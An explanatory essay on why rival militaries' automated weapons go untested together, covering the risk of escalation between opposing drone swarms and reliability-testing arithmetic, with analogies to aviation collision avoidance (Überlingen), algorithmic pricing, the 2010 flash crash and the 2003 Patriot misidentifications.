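# Testing and verifying opposing automated military systems, and how non-cooperation between rivals raises risk

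## What is the problem when two sides' automated weapons have never been tested together?

Armed forces rely on many systems that sense something and respond by program: air defences that fire at incoming missiles, early-warning networks, software that recommends targets, drones that find their own. All of these are automated military systems. An autonomous weapon system is a narrower thing, a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. When two civilian systems have to work side by side and a failure could kill people, their makers normally run them together before anyone depends on them. Rival militaries have strong reasons to keep their systems apart. Their weapons may therefore meet for the first time in a crisis, with seconds to react, and neither side will have seen how the pair behaves. The missing step is joint testing, which means running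 both parties' systems together with both parties' consent. (In US military usage "joint" has another sense: between the services of one country.)

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how two such systems might meet. During a political crisis so severe that both sides believe war could break out, each has deployed a swarm of drones that coordinate among themselves close to the other side's swarm. Software controls the drones because, at that distance, an operator's decision would come too late. It has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, by evading or possibly by shooting back, because drones that wait may be destroyed before they can fire. Then a sensor on one side detects a glint of sunlight, and the software mistakes it for the flame of a rocket.

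The first swarm would then fire at an attack that does not exist, and the second, now under real attack, would return fire as its designers intended. An engineer who tested the second swarm alone would find nothing to correct. The exchange could also start without a misreading. Altmann and Sauer's list of false signs includes sudden, unexpected movements by the adversary, and evasion is a sudden movement. A swarm programmed to dodge when in doubt could trigger an opposing swarm whose software treats a sharp manoeuvre as the start of an attack, even though each program's developers thought it cautious. This would be an interaction failure, meaning harm that arises from two systems acting on each other even though each works as designed.

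Reduced to steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Speed removes the human check. A remote link can cost up to a few seconds and human deliberation a few minutes, and in a close encounter a side that waits that long may lose its drones.
2. Each side's own software therefore fixes its responses, either through rules that programmers wrote in advance or through what the system has learned.
3. The two sides cannot test the two programs together, or train with them together, before they meet.
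4. So neither side knows what the pair will do. The result could be escalation from crisis to war or, in a war already under way, to a higher level of violence.

The argument depends heavily on its third step, but Altmann and Sauer support that step only by appealing to the nature of military conflict. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a scholar of international relations, belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and their article argues for a ban on autonomous weapons. Their advocacy is no reason to dismiss their case, but it is a constructed case that they support with analogies, and they cite no trial of opposing swarms.

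Altmann's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) restated the argument, with the emphasis on duels at short range. Altmann again dismissed joint testing in one sentence as obviously impossible. He then claimed that nobody can predict the outcome when two separately programmed systems interact, but that fast escalation to shooting is plausible if they control armed robots directed against each other. These claims are in slight tension, because an unpredictable outcome might also be that nothing happens. Escalation becomes the more likely result only if designers on both sides have preferred immediate return fire to waiting. Altmann's duel gives them a reason to, since the side that waits may lose its systems before they have launched anything. Regulators can halt trading on a stock exchange after a flash crash, but no authority could step in between two states, and Altmann used the term "flash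 wars" for the rapid, unintended escalation that might follow. He expected similar trouble if states automated offensive cyber operations, and thought the two problems could intensify each other.

### Why minutes matter

The underlying danger is crisis instability, a condition in which a crisis gives either side reason to strike first or to react before it has checked the facts. In a 1985 passage that Altmann and Sauer quote, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described weapons as destabilising if in a crisis they add significant incentives to launch a nuclear attack, and above all to launch quickly, before anyone has had much time to gather reliable information and weigh the options. The same reasoning applies to conventional forces wherever the side that waits expects heavy losses.

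During the Cold War and afterwards, both Washington and Moscow received false indications of nuclear attack, including sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape that someone had accidentally fed into a warning system. People found these errors by checking again, which they had time to do because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber several hours. They also had the hotline between the two capitals, set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hotline is an early example of a confidence-building measure, a step such as notification, information exchange or a rule of conduct that lowers the chance of war by misunderstanding without limiting arms. The glint in Altmann and Sauer's case is much the same error as the sunlit clouds, but officers no longer have time to question it or telephone the other side.

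Whether states will give up that interval depends on policy as much as engineering. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that the United States might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate. Altmann and Sauer read this as a sign that restraint may not last. It also shows that the first step of their argument is a forecast about what governments will choose. That step would be weaker if a government kept its swarms further back or forbade them to fire without approval.

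The second route to war in their article is a deliberate first strike. Uncrewed weapons spare the attacker's soldiers, they may be cheap, and swarms of them are hard to defend against. Together, these features could tempt a leader to attack. Joint testing would do little to reduce that temptation, and might increase it if one side learned from the tests that it would win.

### How much of the decision a person still holds

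Military writers describe human control in terms of a decision loop, which US doctrine divides into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Altmann gives the three usual positions. A human in the loop commands the attack. A human on the loop supervises a weapon that acts on its own, and may be able to intervene. A human out of the loop neither supervises nor influences the weapon. When two swarms are at close quarters, a human on the loop may be of little use, because a supervisor who needs several seconds to understand the scene cannot stop an exchange that lasts one second.

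The line between automatic and autonomous weapons is not sharp. Automatic defences have existed for decades, such as ship guns that track incoming missiles by radar and fire without waiting for an order. They are fixed in place or mounted on a ship or trailer, shoot at objects rather than people, and repeat set actions within tight limits. Autonomous systems would move through open and changing surroundings for long periods and attack many kinds of target, including inhabited vehicles and individuals. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge a considerable grey area, for instance where a defensive system automatically fires back at the source of incoming fire. A narrow task does not guarantee safety either. Altmann points to the US Patriot air-defence missiles that struck friendly forces in the 2003 war against Iraq. For the problem of untested interaction, the label matters less than whether a system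 reacts to the adversary's moves faster than a person can follow, and some automatic defences already do.

Russia and Ukraine both field weapons with autonomous functions, though the public record mostly documents software that takes over late in an attack. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026), operators on both sides routinely designate a target and let software hold the lock for the final seconds, even after jamming has cut the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry reported a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes during 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*, and maintains that a human decides when to use the technology. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported a more autonomous attack, in which a small Russian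 drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, selected its exact target there, most likely propane tanks, hit a wall and killed three people. The evidence came from wreckage that Ukrainian officials examined. The drones had no antennas, and an unencrypted onboard computer held code that listed the kinds of target. Ukraine's former defence minister told Kramer that Ukraine has tested self-targeting systems too. In 2025 Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relayed a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that decided among themselves when to strike a Russian position. By December 2026, according to the analyst Rob Lee in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), Russia was using AI-equipped drones against both Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, with a significant number of recognition errors. Ukraine's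 air force is introducing AI systems for interception, including automated turrets, one of its deputy commanders said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russians use AI to plan attacks on cities*. How far a person controlled a particular attack is often unknown, and the news outlet Anews noted the same limit in public information generally in November 2026.

None of these accounts describes the encounter in the 2017 article. A drone that searches for propane tanks is not reacting to another side's software. An AI-equipped drone approaching an automated turret is a closer match, but the two countries are already at war, so a mistaken shot there could not start one. The war does show that both sides of a conflict can acquire such functions quickly and cheaply. That matters because Altmann and Sauer limited their claim to symmetric settings, and the mechanism they describe does not operate where only one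 side has autonomous weapons.

The war also blurs the three positions in the loop. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) expected operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, but also described a drone that searches for its target alone if it loses contact after an operator has guided it to an area. A person takes part in such an attack, but no one could notice a false sign once contact is lost.

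### Two meanings of "verification"

In engineering, unlike in arms control, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which Altmann quotes, called for rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, realistic tests, analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" in complex operational environments, and retesting of software after changes. These requirements are sensible, but an adversary's swarm is part of the operational environment, and the testers have no specification for it.

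Compliance verification, or checking that a state is keeping an agreement, is hard for autonomous weapons because autonomy lies in software. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may look identical, and the only difference could be a box ticked on a screen. Altmann and Sauer thought that no state would open its weapons software to inspectors, and that a state that did could change the software back within minutes of their leaving. They therefore turned to recording devices that would let investigators reconstruct an attack afterwards. The Zaporizhzhia strike partly supports their view. Investigators could establish what the drone had done only because they recovered a computer that its makers had not encrypted.

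A weapon can pass every engineering check its owner sets and still violate a treaty. Two weapons that both comply with a treaty can still start a fight by reacting to each other, if the treaty does not govern how they interact.

### Tests that do not happen, and tests that could not cover everything

Altmann and Sauer argue that rivals cannot test beforehand how their automated weapons will interact. They make the separate claim that it is technically impossible to think through all the outcomes in advance.

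Two rival governments could physically bring their swarms to the same range, or their programs to the same simulator. If they do not, the reason is secrecy and mistrust, which a different political situation could change. The article's statement that the systems "could not be tested" together is therefore too strong. Its argument requires the weaker claim that they "will not be tested, as things stand", and it cannot support more than that without evidence about how rivals behave.

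Even close allies could not test every way an encounter between their automated systems might unfold, because there are too many possibilities. Suppose each of two systems has ten possible responses to what its sensors detect, and the two exchange ten moves. Each exchange has 100 possible combinations, so the whole encounter has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible courses. A simulator that ran a million of them every second would need about three million years to finish. Real swarms have many more than two members and ten responses.

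Joint tests could still be useful without covering every course an encounter might take. Most of those courses may end harmlessly or resemble one another, and a tester looks for the ones that end badly. In the case of the glint, a single joint run with a deliberate false signal would show whether the second swarm shoots back and whether the first then stops. Neither side has that information today. Altmann himself suggested that AI and robotics researchers study scenarios of interaction between two fleets of autonomous weapons, which implies that he thought they could learn something from doing so.

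The two claims also call for different remedies. If the problem is that rivals will not test together, it makes sense to look for a substitute, or for terms on which they might. But if no test could be complete, even willing partners would need limits on the weapons themselves, such as distance between forces, a delay before return fire, or a person's approval. The results of a joint test would also soon go out of date, because they would apply only to the software versions tested, and either side could install a new one the next day. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed US combat jet, has switched between two companies' autonomy software in mid-flight, and its operators can load new tactics as a software update, the Hindustan Times reported.

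## Why are civilian safety-critical systems tested together and at scale?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or cause grave damage. Civilian engineers who build such systems cannot run every possible encounter between two programs either, but they still test the programs together, because checking one part alone means making assumptions about the others, such as how fast they respond or how often awkward combinations turn up. Checking part A can show only that A is safe if part B behaves in a certain way, and the same is true of checking B. The whole is safe only if both assumptions are true, and someone has to look at both parts to find that out. For the swarm that dodges when in doubt, the unchecked assumption is that nobody will treat a dodge as an attack.

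Well-run industries make false assumptions too. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close, and part of its logic handles encounters with several aircraft at once. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a research centre that works for the US government, found from archived radar data that these encounters were rarer than those with a single aircraft but more common than engineers had expected. Nobody had yet analysed that part of the logic with encounter models, which describe statistically how aircraft come close to each other.

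### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system has probability p of failing in any given hour, independently of other hours. The chance that it runs n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n failure-free hours, a tester can be 95% confident that p is no higher than the value that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, because a higher p would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a run. For small p, that value is about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours, which a single unit would need some 340,000 years to accumulate. One failure during testing raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the software, strictly speaking, restarts the count.

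Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, their developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, demonstrating the difference would take the same fleet about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. More common failures require less driving to test. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that automated cars cause no more of them would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months of driving.

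Aircraft control software belongs in that category. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli used a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, before the first expected failure. Butler and Finelli then examined two possible ways around the problem.

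One approach is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six faults from a program cut its chance of failure per input from 98% to under 0.1%. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and calculated that the program would meet the target once testers had removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

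The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. For very reliable programs, a test of ordinary length can't show whether failures are independent. If two versions really failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it, and the tester would still believe a failure rate that was a thousand times too low.

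Shared errors of this sort are faults in the programs, not interaction failures. But in both cases, nobody can calculate how a pair will behave from the failure rates of its members. Someone has to measure the pair's behavior or find an argument that does not depend on measurement.

Other researchers dispute how much pessimism is warranted. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agreed that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

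For opposing weapons, the billion-hour target may be the wrong one. If two rivals' drones came close to each other 100 times a year and one encounter in 1,000 ended in shooting, they would exchange fire about once a decade. That would be alarming, but 3,000 joint runs without shooting would be enough to rule out a rate that high, and a simulator could complete them quickly. However, the formula assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three thousand calm encounters would reveal little about one in a crisis, when both sides might have switched their software to a more aggressive setting.

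### Why separate tests miss the pairs

When two systems interact, the number of conditions to test multiplies. Suppose the software on each side has 1,000 modes, where a mode is any condition that changes how it responds, such as a lost radio link or an order to hold fire. Each side can try all its own modes in 1,000 tests, but those 2,000 tests would cover none of the million possible pairs. Showing that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 goes wrong for every pair would take 3,000 runs without a failure for each pair, or three billion in total. Adding a third system with 1,000 modes would turn the million pairs into a billion triples. These figures count only the conditions at the start of an encounter, not the possible sequences of moves that follow.

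Aviation engineers sample encounters in proportion to how often they happen instead of working through such a list, which no industry does. This sampling requires a good record of how aircraft behave when they fly near each other.

### How two aircraft agree to miss each other

A TCAS unit sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's bearing, distance and altitude, and the time until that aircraft will be closest to its own. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the pilots when that time falls below 48 seconds. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, and the pilots should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each unit then keeps recalculating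 and can strengthen or reverse its advice, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US aviation regulator's account of an accident.

The two units can coordinate because they follow a common standard, which also makes testing easier because one program can simulate both sides of an encounter. Kuchar (2005) described the evaluation that the international community requires before it certifies collision avoidance systems. Engineers build a model of encounters in the airspace, run the avoidance system through millions of them in fast simulation, and examine how the results change when components fail. Uncrewed aircraft in the same airspace must also work with TCAS and air traffic control.

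The final test of a safety-critical system has to cover the whole system, as it did for version 7.1 of TCAS, which helps aircraft avoid collisions. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and RTCA, an American standards body, had confirmed the benefits of two changes to the logic in separate studies. MIT Lincoln Laboratory then assessed the complete version using 500,000 sample encounters.

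The successor, ACAS X, chooses its advice by weighing the probabilities of what may happen next. Aerospace America reported that by the time the regulator began flight tests, developers had run the airliner version through millions of simulated encounters and 180,000 real ones recorded by radar near busy airports. Related versions serve helicopters and large and small uncrewed aircraft, according to MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, produced for Europe's aviation safety agency, compared the airliner version with TCAS 7.1 in encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours.

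That is ten times the three billion hours in the calculation above, and engineers reached it because a simulator can skip the long stretches of flight in which no other aircraft comes near. The simulator's encounter model draws on some 12 million flight hours of European radar data, or about one recorded hour for every 2,500 simulated. The result is only as reliable as that model, because simulating more hours cannot add a kind of encounter the model leaves out. Rival militaries could build a simulator just as fast, but they have no comparable record of how their automated forces behave towards each other in a crisis.

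### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. At 21:34:49 the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later the two TCAS units issued coordinated advice, "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing. A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that the TCAS advice was to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their unit's advice. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS advice, killing all 71 people on board.

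The controller was working alone at two screens about ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and main telephone line. A colleague in Karlsruhe who could see the danger tried three times to call him. He was busy at the other screen when the Boeing's crew radioed, 13 seconds before the impact, that they were descending on TCAS advice.

The two TCAS units had interacted as their designers intended. The failure arose because TCAS and the controller gave conflicting instructions, and the system did not show the controller what it had told the pilots. In its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, listed poor integration of TCAS into aviation among the causes, and called the rules for its use "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The Tupolev's flight manual gave priority to the controller's instructions,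 while the manual of the Boeing's operator followed clear American guidance to obey TCAS. According to the FAA account, each crew acted as its training prescribed, so at the level of the crews this was an interaction failure.

Pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even against a controller's instruction, according to investigators quoted by FlightGlobal. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that international rules had left room for regulators and manufacturers to interpret the procedure differently. There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS, according to a pilot's account, *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012). Simulations that assumed pilots would obey TCAS could not have exposed the conflict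 between the manuals. A joint exercise with crews from both airlines might have done so, if its planners had thought to have a controller contradict TCAS.

The investigators recommended that TCAS send its advisories to controllers as well, according to a passage that crashskyguide (2004) posted on a pilots' forum in *Sky-crashGuide report released*. TCAS and controllers' instructions still came into conflict on 10 June 2011, when a Germanwings Airbus and a business jet came close over Switzerland. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* examined the incident. One crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions, and the vertical gap shrank to 50 feet, according to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on the same forum.

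### Joint tests within one country

Even though a country's armed services share a government and an adversary, testing each one separately leaves gaps. Following a 1970 report by a defence panel, the United States set up a Joint Test and Evaluation programme in 1972. DOT&E's *Joint Test and Evaluation (JT&E)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office, describes its subject as joint requirements that the individual services cannot test "economically or effectively" on their own.

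One project in the 2024 fiscal year aimed to cut the time needed to strike back at North Korean artillery from minutes to seconds, using software that automatically passes data between separate systems. Testers tried draft procedures at an air base in Nevada, then in South Korea with the units that would use them. Like most of the programme's projects, this one produced tactics and procedures. It did not measure how often the linked systems interact dangerously, so the programme provides stronger evidence that separate tests are inadequate than that joint tests have made weapons safe.

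The US military has historically focused operational testing on individual systems, and their combined effects are not typically a major test requirement, according to the National Academies' *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021). If a test of several systems reveals a problem, there may be no mechanism for changing the design.

### What rivals lack

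Aviation can test jointly because of conditions that took decades to build, and rival militaries lack most of them.

| Condition | Civil aviation | Rival militaries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared specification | TCAS units follow one standard and coordinate their advice | Lacking: each side keeps its weapons' responses secret |
| Regulator | Aviation authorities can demand evidence before they approve a system | Lacking: no authority stands above both states |
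| Incident reports | BFU published its findings on Überlingen | Largely lacking: a report could expose a weakness |
| Records of encounters | Radar stations supply millions of hours of data | Partial: each side can watch the other's forces, but seldom their automated responses |
| Common interest in success | Both crews want the aircraft to miss | Partial: both may want to avoid an accidental war, but each wants to win a deliberate one |

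States that distrust each other can examine a shared failure when the technology is civilian and the findings give neither an advantage in war. Russia and the United States, for example, both took part in the Überlingen investigation through accredited representatives, under existing international rules. Politics alone therefore does not explain the difference between civilian and military testing.

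### The hard case of competing car makers

The claim that civilian makers normally test interacting systems together may not hold for automated cars. Their makers are commercial rivals with software to protect, and their cars will meet on public roads. Kalra and Paddock's calculation counts the miles a fleet drives, regardless of what else is on the road. Waymo reports, from its own comparison, that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Neither source shows whether competing makers test their cars against each other before release.

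A fleet's mileage is weak evidence about how safely its cars interact with another maker's. Suppose two makers' cars each account for 1% of traffic and all vehicles mix at random. Only 1% of the first maker's encounters are then with the second maker's cars. After 275 million miles without a death, the first maker has good evidence about traffic that consists mostly of human drivers, but its upper bound on the risk from meeting the other maker's cars is a hundred times looser. That bound will tighten as the fleets grow, so the joint testing takes place on public roads.

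Regulators can tolerate untested interactions between competing makers' cars more easily than anyone could tolerate them between armed swarms. Traffic law gives the cars a rough shared specification, and a car that cannot interpret what another is doing can usually slow down or stop. A collision between two cars does not spread to the rest of their fleets, and the makers can correct the software before the next encounter. Armed swarms have no equally safe way to stop, and the first encounter between opposing swarms could start a war.

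## What happens when separately built automated systems meet?

Much of the evidence about how separately written programs behave together comes from outside warfare, and the simplest case concerns the price of a textbook. In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each asked more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011), a biologist who uses the book, describes how he worked out the sellers' pricing rules by following the listings. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

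Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen's best guess was that bordeebook did not own a copy, hoped its better customer ratings would win an order anyway, and charged enough extra to buy the book elsewhere if that happened. Either program would change its price once and stop if its competitor's price stayed fixed, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.2684 (0.9983 × 1.270589) in every round. At one round a day, the price doubled roughly every three days.

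Eisen's figures fit these rules closely. Starting from $3,536,675.57, an early price he recorded, eight rounds of the rules give a price within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again about 1.2706 times as much. According to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), bordeebook was still asking $956.98 for a used copy a week later, when profnath had dropped out and a larger seller wanted $197.67 for a better copy.

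### When responses settle and when they run away

Neither seller could have found the fault by studying its own program. Two copies of profnath's program would have undercut each other by 0.17% a turn, and the price would have drifted slowly down. Bordeebook's program would have been stable, and would have passed a test, against any competitor that charged less than about 78.7% of bordeebook's price, because the product of the two programs' multipliers would then have been below 1.

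The same condition holds more generally. Let x and y be the sizes of two sides' responses, with x = ay + c and y = bx + d. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, and c and d are the sizes of each side's response when the other does nothing. If all four numbers are positive and ab is less than 1, the responses settle at fixed levels, with x = (c + ad)/(1 − ab). If ab is 1 or more, they grow until something outside the equations stops them. Real responses are seldom linear, but the same test applies near any given state if a and b measure how strongly each side reacts to a small change by the other.

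Suppose side A deploys ten drones plus 0.8 for every opposing drone it detects, and side B deploys ten plus 1.1 for every drone it detects. The product of the two multipliers is 0.88, and the numbers settle at 150 drones for A and 175 for B. If B's programmers raise their multiplier to 1.2, the numbers settle at 450 and 550. If they raise it again to 1.3, the product exceeds 1, at 1.04, and both forces grow until one side runs out of drones. The two increases are small and equal, but B's programmers cannot tell which one is dangerous unless they know A's multiplier.

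The speed of the interaction determines whether anyone can intervene. The booksellers' rules would need about 51 rounds to raise the price from $134.97 back to its peak. At one round a day that takes seven weeks, which leaves plenty of time for a person to look at the price, but at one round a second it takes less than a minute.

### What weapons add

Prices on Amazon rose a little every day, in public view, whereas weapons software may do nothing until some measure of threat crosses a threshold, and then fire. Neither side reacts below its threshold, which is one reason calm encounters reveal little about a crisis. Once a threshold is crossed, the response can be far larger than whatever triggered it. Thresholds can also make a pair of systems safer, because small disturbances die out when neither side responds to them. The pair becomes dangerous when one side's response to a doubtful signal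 is large enough to cross the other side's threshold, as in Altmann and Sauer's case of the glint.

Another difference is that a military adversary has good reason to deceive the other side's software. Neither bookseller seems to have tried to fool the other's program, although Eisen and the people he talked to soon began to wonder how someone could exploit such predictable rules. An adversary that works out which movements trigger the other side's software can avoid them, or use them to provoke a shot and present itself as the victim. Designers therefore have to guard against tricks as well as noise, and these protections may conflict, because making a program harder to trick into holding fire may make it easier to trick into firing.

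Profnath also reversed the price spiral by changing one price. But after two swarms have exchanged fire, a government may have lost ships or people, and correcting the software does not remove its reason to retaliate.

These additions make the outcome harder to predict, but they do not all make war more likely. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, a Yale law note, Leys says it is impossible to know in advance how autonomous weapons will play a game of Chicken. But he argues that, under the right legal rules, bringing such weapons into a crisis might help prevent unintended escalation.

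### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide a larger case, with many programs instead of two. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss, closing 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American markets, spent nearly five months reconstructing the event and published the result as *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010).

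It began when a program set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, without taking the price into account. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. it sold about 35,000 of them for roughly $1.9 billion, according to the inquiry, as quoted in *The Flash Crash*, a later study of high-frequency trading. At the same prices, the whole order would have been worth about $4 billion.

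Other firms' programs then spread and intensified the fall. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the combined selling pushed the futures down by about 3%. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, began to pass the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the inquiry's findings in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Despite this heavy trading, the group absorbed very little of the selling. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

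At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts trade, stopped trading in them for five seconds. In its evidence to the Senate Banking Committee (2010), the exchange said the price had just fallen 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. Slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010) date the start of the rebound to this pause. The timing does not prove that the pause caused the recovery, but it fits the mechanism, because a feedback loop needs repeated rounds of trading and the pause interrupted them. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, the CFTC commissioner called for standard "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading when prices move too violently.

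The inquiry concluded that automated selling programs and other trading algorithms can quickly drive out willing buyers when they interact. These kinds of algorithms were already familiar in the market, but their behavior in normal trading had not shown how they would interact on a bad day.

Deception may have played a part too. In April 2015, according to Encyclopedia.pub, the US Justice Department charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation. The charges included spoofing, which means placing orders one plans to cancel in order to mislead others, and covered orders in E-mini contracts just before the crash. Regulators had time-stamped records that linked trades to accounts, but the charges still came nearly five years after the crash. After a clash between two swarms, each government would have only its own records and would have to decide within hours whether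 the other side had meant to attack.

The automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange could stop everyone at once, so waiting put nobody at a disadvantage. Between two states, as Altmann pointed out, no authority could step in, so a pause usually has to come from within one of the two forces. Leys describes such a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its crew had been out of contact with their command for two days and believed that the Americans were trying to kill them. The officers could use the submarine's nuclear torpedoes without asking Moscow, but only if the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, agreed. He refused, so the pause came from a rule within one navy and the judgement of one officer.

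### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the largely automatic mode of operation of Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, contributed to the loss of two allied aircraft. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, says the Americans had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that Patriot had classified that aircraft as a ballistic missile.

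Several weaknesses combined in the Tornado's case. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were loose enough for an aircraft to meet them. Because such missiles threaten the battery itself, the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft answers a coded radio challenge, should have been a second safeguard, but Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's IFF had failed and that no single cause was to blame. According to a copy of the inquiry's summary on a pilots' forum, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the battery was also working without voice and data links to its headquarters, which might have made it harder to receive another set of identification codes.

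The crew were the last safeguard, and their training had weakened it. According to the British summary, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado. Hawley came to a similar view of the wider organisation. Over some 25 years, Patriot had gradually changed from a weapon that soldiers operated into one that they supervised, but their training still consisted largely of drills. Earlier operational tests had shown that the automated logic misclassified targets. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it.

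American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, so Patriot shot down only about one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The two figures differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the error rate per flight had stayed the same, about 0.2% of the engagements would have been mistakes. In a crisis in which nobody has attacked, all engagements are mistakes, however low the error rate per flight.

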